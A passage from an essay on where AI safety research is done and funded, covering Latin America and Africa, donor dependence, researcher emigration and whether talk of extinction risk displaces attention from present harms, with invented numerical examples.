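A seat on the panel lets a researcher influence how the UN describes the evidence, but it doesn't produce any new evidence. The panel's first output could include the antibiotics mistranslation mentioned earlier only because somebody had tested translation into Tigrinya. A member from Nigeria can point out that nobody has checked how chatbots respond to indirect talk of suicide in Hausa, but somebody in Nigeria or elsewhere would still need a grant to find out.

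Other efforts pay for people to attend meetings. The Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* (2026) reports that the MAP-AI coalition covered travel to India's February 2026 summit for about four dozen academics and civil society experts from the Global Majority. That figure does not measure what the participants changed.

Research ICT Africa's *Learning from the Just AI Conference* (2026), which gives the participants' view, says wider involvement helped to move the summit towards development and fairer access to AI, but that academics and civil society still had limited influence over the agenda and the decisions. The claim of limited influence is more convincing, because participants have little reason to play down their own influence. India's government wanted to discuss development anyway, so the summit's move in that direction is weak evidence that wider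 involvement caused it.

In July 2026, Brazil and 28 other countries, including Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia, signed an agreement to create a Chinese-led alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai, according to Exame's *Brasil e outros 28 países assinam acordo para criação de órgão global* (2026). It is too new to have results. Its contribution to research capacity will depend on whether it pays for independent work, including work that finds faults in Chinese models.

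### Join, build or adapt?

The Brazilian researcher who mapped Latin America's safety work distinguishes three strategies: joining institutions in the North, building separate ones, and remaking northern methods for local use. The third is called *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism, after the Brazilian modernists of the 1920s, who proposed to devour foreign influences and turn them into something of their own.

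| Strategy | Latin American example | Result so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join | Fellowships and joint papers with researchers abroad | Papers on central alignment topics | Jobs and senior staff stay in the North |
| Build | LatamGPT, the regional language model | A working model, but no systematic safety tests that the Brazilian researcher could find | Expensive, and control does not guarantee safety |
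| Adapt | MiJaBench, the English and Portuguese test of hateful requests | A finding that matters in both languages | Relies on methods and models from elsewhere |

LatamGPT shows the limits of building a regional model. Latin America has more control over it than over a foreign chatbot, because Chile's national AI centre coordinates it and its computers are at a Chilean university. But without safety tests, a clinic has no particular reason to trust its medical advice. The project also isn't completely independent of foreign companies, since Amazon's cloud business paid for part of it.

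MiJaBench makes a good case for adapting standard Northern methods. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás adapted red-teaming for Brazil, and developers in California can use their findings about English. A test like this costs far less to build than a language model. The obvious next steps are a Spanish safety test on the same scale and a test of jailbreaks in an Indigenous language, neither of which Latin America has. Researchers who already work on translating Quechua, Guaraní and Nahuatl could help with the second.

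One successful benchmark is weak evidence for a strategy, though, and the Brazilian researcher who compares the three strategies is open about preferring adaptation. Adapting also seems to need a local institution to work in and foreign colleagues to learn from, so some people have to pursue the other two strategies first. The Goiás team could adapt red-teaming because Brazil had already built strong university groups in language processing, and members of the Buenos Aires hub learned their methods from foreign courses and competitions.

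The pattern is similar outside Latin America. Kenya combined two of the strategies by joining the international network and then contributing its own fraud cases to the shared tests. Singapore also adapted English tests, but it had the resources to lead the work itself. Creating an African institute would be an example of building, and the experience of LatamGPT suggests that the institute's founders should decide early what it will test and for whom, rather than assume that African ownership will settle these questions.

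### Trained people leave

Nobody seems to have counted how many people trained in Latin America leave for safety jobs abroad, or how many return. Brazil's government considers the emigration of AI specialists in general a serious problem. Its national plan offers scholarships that top up the salaries of AI specialists in companies, so that fewer of them move to competing markets. The April 2025 table lists a planned R$600 million for this, 15 times the sum for the trustworthy AI centre. The scholarships are not specifically for safety researchers, and a student who wants to study deception in models may find no Brazilian employer, and so have no salary for the state to top up.

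Whether emigration is a loss depends on the purpose of the training. If an Argentine researcher moves to London and finds a better way to detect deceptive models, people in Argentina benefit as much as people in Britain. For that kind of work, a programme that sends its best students abroad has succeeded. But a Chilean hospital that needs someone to test its chatbot gains very little from a Chilean researcher who has moved to Berkeley.

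Researchers who leave can also keep working on problems at home. Four of the 25 people who wrote the African agenda listed European universities as their affiliations. One of them, Sumaya Nur Adan at Oxford, also co-wrote the paper, discussed earlier, on who can evaluate AI independently. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge may find it easier to meet people from AI companies and raise African concerns with them, but they are less able to supervise a student in Accra every week.

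The most serious cost is probably the loss of future mentors, and a simple model with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a city trains ten researchers a year, and a fixed share of those still there leaves each year. After many years, the numbers settle:

| | Researchers in the city | Of these, trained at least five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trained a year, 30% leave each year | 33 | 6 |
| 20 trained a year, 30% leave each year | 67 | 11 |
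| 10 trained a year, 10% leave each year | 100 | 59 |

Doubling the number of trainees doubles the number of experienced researchers, but cutting annual departures from 30% to 10% multiplies it by more than ten, because people have to stay for several years to become experienced. The difference might be smaller in practice, since people are probably most likely to leave soon after training. Still, a donor who wants a field to support itself should care at least as much about jobs for graduates as about adding training places.

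A permanent laboratory in Buenos Aires would be the obvious place to create such jobs, and the hub's members have already shown they can do the work. It would be cheaper for organisations in Berkeley or London to hire people remotely. Those hired would stay in their city as possible mentors, though their jobs would still depend on money from abroad.

### When one or two donors pay

Foreign donors fund most of the safety programmes described here. In Latin America, smaller funders from the effective altruism movement add to Coefficient Giving's grants by supporting the community groups. The FTX collapse showed how quickly such money can disappear. The Volkswagen Foundation's grant for the pan-African project is due to end in March 2030.

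Donors may also influence what people study. The subjects follow the source of the money fairly closely:

| Who pays | What the money has supported |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving and related funders | Safety communities and training in Latin America |
| British and Canadian aid agencies | AI laboratories at African universities and a hub on safety, peace and security |
| Volkswagen Foundation | African AI policy and rights |
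| A Latin American development bank and Amazon | LatamGPT |
| Brazil's government | Supercomputers, chips and a centre for trustworthy AI |

This doesn't prove that donors set the agenda, because researchers may apply to funders who already share their interests. The two explanations are hard to separate even in a single case. An employee of IDRC, which co-funds the Cape Town hub, was one of the 25 people who wrote the African agenda. He may have steered it towards IDRC's interests, or IDRC may have hired him because he already shared them. Better evidence would come from what groups do when their funding changes. If a group that loses a grant for alignment research switches to election disinformation within a year, the donor was probably choosing the subject.

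Taking money from several unrelated donors would make a programme less vulnerable to one of them withdrawing, but each has its own forms and deadlines, and a group with three staff could spend much of its time on them. Donors could reduce the risk by promising a year's notice before they stop funding a programme and by paying for university posts that outlast the grant.

National funding makes researchers depend on their own government instead of a foreign donor. Brazil's centre has two years of money from a government that announced it while the president was running for re-election. A government is also an awkward sponsor for research into its own conduct. Ugandan researchers who wanted to study how often the police search number-plate records could hardly expect their government to pay for it. A foreign grant may be more independent for such work, even if it lasts only three or four years.

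## Is the uneven attention a mistake or a reasonable division of labour?

Researchers in a few cities, paid by a few donors, could still be studying the right subjects. To show that they aren't, critics need an argument that leads from who the researchers and donors are to what they overlook. It runs roughly like this:

1. A small group, concentrated in a few places, decides most of what AI safety researchers study.
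2. People notice and fund the risks close to them.
3. Some severe risks lie far from that group.
4. So some severe risks are underweighted.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the first three statements, because whether a risk is underweighted also depends on what further work would achieve. All three could be true even if lawyers and economists were already studying the distant risks, or if more research would do little to reduce them.

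### Undone science beside the refineries

Sociologists who study undone science, the research that affected groups want but nobody funds or finishes, give a reason to expect gaps of this kind. Drawing on earlier work by co-author David Hess, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) argue in *Undone Science* that elites set the priorities of public and private funders, and because research is expensive, the knowledge produced tends to reflect elites' interests and assumptions. The missing knowledge is often what a weaker group would need to challenge an industry or a government. This is only a tendency, because elites disagree, funders differ and some projects cost very little. Hess's later book, also titled *Undone Science*, applies the idea to movements that try to change whole industries.

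In one of the cases that Frickel and colleagues describe, people living beside refineries and chemical plants in Louisiana and California suspected that the fumes made them ill, but they had little research to go on. In the 1990s campaigners began using "buckets", cheap devices that collect air for a few minutes, for example while a plant is burning off gas. To get a general picture of air quality, regulators sampled for 24 hours every sixth day, which hides short peaks. Laboratories analysed both kinds of sample by the same federal method, so officials couldn't blame the bucket readings on the device. After residents of Norco, Louisiana, found high concentrations of toxic chemicals, Shell began an extensive monitoring programme there.

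But Louisiana's legal limits were averages over eight hours or a year. When campaigners announced in 2001 that benzene near another refinery was 29 times the legal limit, experts objected that a sample of a few minutes of air can't be compared with such an average. Shell's programme also measured long-term averages, so the additional data didn't answer the residents' question of whether short peaks were making them ill.

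A standard test can have the same effect in AI safety. Kenyans who add Kiswahili questions to an international test get results that experts elsewhere accept. But if the test scores only single answers, it can't show how many errors a Kenyan clinic would catch.

### Do people study the risks closest to them?

The first premise fits funding better than it fits papers. One donor dominates independent grants, and a handful of companies decide which dangers their safety frameworks cover. But most safety papers at the big machine-learning conferences now come from outside the dedicated safety organisations. Those papers still concentrate on a few topics, perhaps because a small group made those topics prestigious, or because anyone with an open-weight model can work on them.

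The best comparison for the second premise is health research, where researchers can count both the papers and the harm. *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research* (Evans, Shim and Ioannidis, 2014) compared the number of papers on 111 conditions with the years of healthy life lost to each. Within a country, every additional 10 million years lost to a condition was associated with about 74% more papers on it by that country's researchers. Worldwide, conditions that took more years of healthy life did not have more papers written about them.

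These results fit together because rich countries publish most of the papers and mainly study their own illnesses. Poor countries also study their own illnesses, but publish far fewer papers. According to *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* (2020), almost 70% of papers from low-income countries are about the types of disease that cause more than 70% of the burden there.

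Research priorities also change slowly. In *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden, and impact of US public funding withdrawal*, Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025) analysed 8.6 million papers. The mismatch between research and disease fell by about half between 1999 and 2019, but almost entirely because infectious diseases declined. The division of papers among diseases hardly changed. Covid-19 was an exception, as the share of papers on respiratory infections and tuberculosis rose from 3% to between 12% and 14% within two years. However, the pandemic also struck the countries that do most of the research, so it doesn't show that those countries would react as fast to a disease confined to poor countries.

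The second premise is plausible for AI safety, although the health figures can't prove it. Health ministries answer to local patients and voters, whereas a philanthropist can fund work on anything anywhere. AI safety's founders worried about machines that didn't exist yet, but a risk can be close to people in other ways. Singh and Vale, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, borrow the idea of a "sexy" risk, one that is sudden, easy to picture, related to technology and clearly the business of a particular academic field. A runaway AI suits computer scientists' skills much better than a welfare office that refuses to hear appeals.

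### Would a catastrophe hit poor countries hardest?

People who call extinction a rich-world worry have to explain why poor countries would be spared. Abungu and colleagues, who expect highly capable AI to do disproportionate damage in the Global South, note how fast foreign technology can spread there. In 2011 less than 1% of people in Myanmar had internet access. By 2020 about 44% did. Myanmar was far from the companies that built the new platforms, but by then people had used them to spread hate speech that made ethnic violence worse.

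If Abungu and colleagues are right, a researcher in London who finds a way to keep advanced AI under control is also protecting people in Myanmar. That weakens the third premise for the hazard itself, but weakens it less for the rest of the threat model. Weak courts and armed groups, for example, could make the same hazard more destructive in one country than in another, and the researcher in London is still far from them.

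Singh and Vale go much further, claiming that people in the South already face dangers of "equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those predicted from superintelligence. They reason that a danger's severity depends on how exposed and vulnerable people are, as well as on the hazard itself. Their examples include a weapon in Libya, reported by UN experts in 2021, that could find its own targets, chatbots that replace call-centre workers in the Philippines, and the mining and electronic waste that AI hardware requires. These harms are serious, but Singh and Vale give no estimate to show that they equal human extinction, which would also kill people in the South.

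The third premise does not depend on that claim. A risk can be severe and arise far from Berkeley without threatening all of humanity. Examples would be someone spending months in a Ugandan cell after a false face-recognition alert, or a chatbot failing to recognise that a user writing in Hausa is suicidal.

### Are other fields already doing the work?

Economists did the two large studies of surveillance exports and policing described earlier, labour researchers know far more about data work than machine-learning researchers do, and lawyers responded to the June 2026 suspension within days. AI safety researchers could reasonably leave these subjects to them. Relying on AI ethics researchers would be less reasonable, because few of their conference papers are mainly about surveillance, data work or the Global South.

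The work most likely to go undone needs skills from two fields. For example, testing whether rushed labelling makes a safety filter worse would require knowledge of both labour research and machine learning. Dividing the work between researchers in the two fields succeeds only if they exchange results.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do. The study surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Researchers of all kinds agreed that studies with people, such as interviews and experiments, produce valuable evidence, but technical researchers tended to value them less and worked with other disciplines less often. The main obstacles to such studies were a lack of time, money and access to participants. About 91% of survey respondents were in North America or Europe, and most recruitment was through an interdisciplinary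 conference. People who dislike working across fields would probably not attend, so the true divide may be wider.

In other cases more research isn't the remedy, whoever does it. Frickel and colleagues use the term "undoable science" for research that would take more money or better methods than anyone has. Their example is a dispute over chlorine. Thousands of chemicals are chlorinated, far too many for a government to test one at a time. Environmental campaigners and a US-Canadian advisory commission therefore wanted to treat them as a class, phase out most uses and make industry prove that any exceptions were safe. In their view, calling for more tests of single chemicals supported a system that could never keep up.

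Nobody can test every model in every language and clinic. A health ministry that required suppliers to prove their chatbots were safe in local use might prevent more harm than another benchmark would. Drivers who are tracked in Uganda likewise need legal protection more than research. Such risks may have enough researchers but get too little attention from governments.

### Influence at the companies

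People who work on model risk also have a good reason to live in San Francisco or London, because researchers near the leading companies have more influence on models. Someone who knows a model's developers may be able to get a fault fixed for every user in the world, while a stranger in Accra might report the same fault and get no reply. In the invented example of the two districts, a better chatbot helped most where there were no doctors, but nobody there had the power to change it.

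But influence over developers helps only once somebody has found the fault. People who speak Hausa and know how local patients talk about suicide are much more likely to notice that a chatbot misses the signs. People with no prospect of a job at the company may also be more willing to publish the result. Having some researchers close to the developers and others close to the users would be sensible. At present the second group is tiny, with perhaps ten people in all of Africa by the narrow count mentioned earlier.

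### Would a wider field ask different questions?

Adding researchers in new places might not change the agenda. Members of the Buenos Aires hub work mostly on the same technical questions as their northern peers, such as how to monitor a model's reasoning. They may have concluded that these questions matter most. But most of the people who provide their courses and grants, or write papers with them, already think so.

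Frickel and colleagues describe something similar in British breast cancer research. One leading charity depended on women who raised money and campaigned for it, several of them patients. Very few wanted a say in what its scientists studied, and one doubted that laypeople could contribute much to that choice. After about thirty years of growing activism, possible environmental causes of the disease were still a marginal subject. A smaller group of campaigners considered that research undone, but most did not, so members of "the affected community" would have disagreed if asked.

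In other fields, newcomers have changed the questions researchers ask. Anthropologists once agreed almost unanimously that early humans used carved stones mainly for hunting. Dellsén notes in *The Epistemic Impact of Theorizing* that a serious rival theory, in which the stones were for preparing edible plants, appeared only after many women joined the field in the 1970s. *Intersectional inequalities in science* (2022) cites evidence that women are more likely than men to include female subjects in medical research. It also cites evidence that Black applicants to the US National Institutes of Health won fewer grants, largely because they more often proposed subjects with low success rates, such as health disparities. New researchers may therefore bring new questions but struggle to get funding to study them.

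The Brazilian team that tested models' refusals in Portuguese chose its own research question, perhaps because it had the support of a strong university group. If so, a researcher's employer and funder affect the choice of topic more than nationality does. A donor could test this by offering the Buenos Aires hub a grant with no conditions on the subject.

### What a field's origins can and can't show

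Some critics distrust AI safety because of its intellectual history. Silva and Oduro rely on Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace many of the movement's ideas to early eugenics through related philosophies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Even if this history is right in every detail, it doesn't follow that advanced AI is safe.

Srinivasan's *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* uses an example from ancient Greece to explain why a belief's origin doesn't show that it is false. The philosopher Xenophanes remarked that the Greeks imagined gods in human form, and that horses, if they could draw, would draw gods like horses. This makes Greek religion look suspect, but the gods could still have resembled humans. Inferring that a belief is false from its origin is called the genetic fallacy, and it can also be dangerous. Hans Reichenbach, who insisted on separating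 how a theory arose from whether the evidence supports it, seems to have been responding to the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his.

A more careful critic would say only that the belief that AI is dangerous is perhaps unjustified, because people who learned to fear AI in Oxford or Berkeley might have believed the opposite had they studied elsewhere. Srinivasan doubts this argument too. The critic has to assume that those people formed the belief by a bad method, such as copying their friends, when they would say that they weighed the arguments. The same argument would also count against a critic who learned to distrust Silicon Valley in a sociology department. Experiments can test whether models deceive their testers, regardless of who first thought of the danger.

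A field's origins are better evidence of what it has failed to consider. The philosopher Kathleen Okruhlik argued in 1994 that scientists can only choose the best of the theories that somebody has proposed. If all of those share a mistaken assumption, the winner will too, however fair the tests. Dellsén objects that scientists can sometimes judge a theory to be probably true or false, rather than merely better than its rivals. But he reaches a similar conclusion. When someone thinks of a plausible rival, scientists learn that the old theory had more competition than they realised, so they should trust it a little less, even without new data.

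Dellsén's objection is weaker when the choice is about money, because dividing a budget always requires comparing options. Even a donor who ranks ten risks with great care will miss an eleventh that nobody suggested. If everyone who drew up the list has a similar background, the donor has a reason to ask other people for an eleventh, though this doesn't prove that one exists. The same caution applies to lists drawn up elsewhere, since ministers who are struggling to keep clinics open also overlook risks. African governments' strategies, for example, hardly mention misaligned AI.

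### Does talk of extinction displace present harms?

Like some of the Latin American critics, Singh and Vale write that far-off apocalypses distract from real dangers in the South. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) replies to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Some safety advocates have encouraged the suspicion that such talk is a distraction. Silva and Oduro report that when Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

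Displacement could mean that the public stops worrying about present harms, that legislators spend their time on something else, or that money and researchers move. The best evidence concerns the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated different effects of AI.

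The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than a catastrophe. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests. But there was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

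*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes from this research that the claim about distraction is simply untrue, but the evidence is too limited to support that. Participants read five headlines once, which is very different from years of news coverage. They were members of the public with no research budget to divide, and none lived in the Global South.

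The evidence on research is weaker. The conference counts gave little sign that safety research had displaced ethics research, and Silva and Oduro also count 69 ethics papers focused on race in 2025, up from 17 in 2020. But counts can't show what would have happened without the growth in safety research. A better test, which nobody seems to have run, would compare universities that narrowly won a large safety grant with others that narrowly missed one, and count their academic posts in AI ethics and human rights five years later.

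Campaigners can also displace research by making it disreputable. In one case reported by Frickel and colleagues, 41 researchers at prestigious American universities described subjects that they or their colleagues avoided. Some wouldn't experiment on primates for fear of animal rights activists, and others avoided studies that taught alcoholics to drink in moderation. They made these choices without a funder having to refuse a grant. Similarly, a student who hears that extinction is science fiction, or that surveillance isn't "real" safety research, may quietly choose another subject.

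### An invented example: one more researcher

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a donor can pay for one more researcher to work on either of two risks. The first is a catastrophe caused by uncontrolled AI, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100 million people. The second is clinic chatbots giving dangerous advice in languages that developers rarely test, which kills 3,000 people a year.

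| | Catastrophe | Clinic chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| Safety researchers already working on it | 1,000 | 20 |
| Fall in expected deaths for every 1% more researchers | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths prevented a year by one more researcher | 5 | 15 |

The third row is the chance of progress. It is higher for the chatbots because researchers can see the errors and check whether a remedy worked. Adding one person to the catastrophe group increases its size by 0.1%, which reduces expected deaths by 0.005%, or 5. Adding one person to the chatbot group increases its size by 5%, which reduces expected deaths by 0.5%, or 15. The chatbots are therefore the better choice, even though the catastrophe's expected toll is 33 times as high.

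Now suppose that 180 people in public health and human rights already work on the chatbot problem, making 200 in all. Or suppose that the catastrophe is more or less likely:

| Assumptions | Catastrophe: expected deaths prevented | Clinic chatbots: expected deaths prevented | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 5 | 15 | Chatbots |
| Researchers in other fields counted | 5 | 1.5 | Catastrophe |
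| Other fields counted, catastrophe ten times less likely | 0.5 | 1.5 | Chatbots |
| Starting numbers, catastrophe ten times more likely | 50 | 15 | Catastrophe |

People who agree about the chatbots can therefore disagree about where the donor's money should go. A careful person could find out how many researchers work in other fields, though only those whose work reduces the same deaths should count. If the 180 researchers study how clinics work and none can test a model, a safety researcher who joined them might achieve more than the table suggests.

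The probability of catastrophe is much harder to estimate. In a survey cited by Hoes and Gilardi, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Spread evenly over 50 years, that is the 1 in 1,000 a year used here. But extinction would kill about 80 times as many people as the invented catastrophe, so one more researcher would prevent 400 expected deaths a year instead of 5. On the starting numbers, the chatbots would then be the better choice only if the yearly chance of extinction were below about 1 in 27,000, or if researchers could reduce it far less than assumed in the table. No experiment can establish either number, which is why some people find this reasoning decisive and others refuse to set priorities by it.

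The calculation also treats researchers as interchangeable. A Hausa speaker who knows the clinics might achieve four times as much on the chatbots as the average researcher. Even with the other fields counted, she would prevent 6 deaths a year by working on the chatbots, compared with 5 by working on the invented catastrophe, if she were as good at that as the average researcher.
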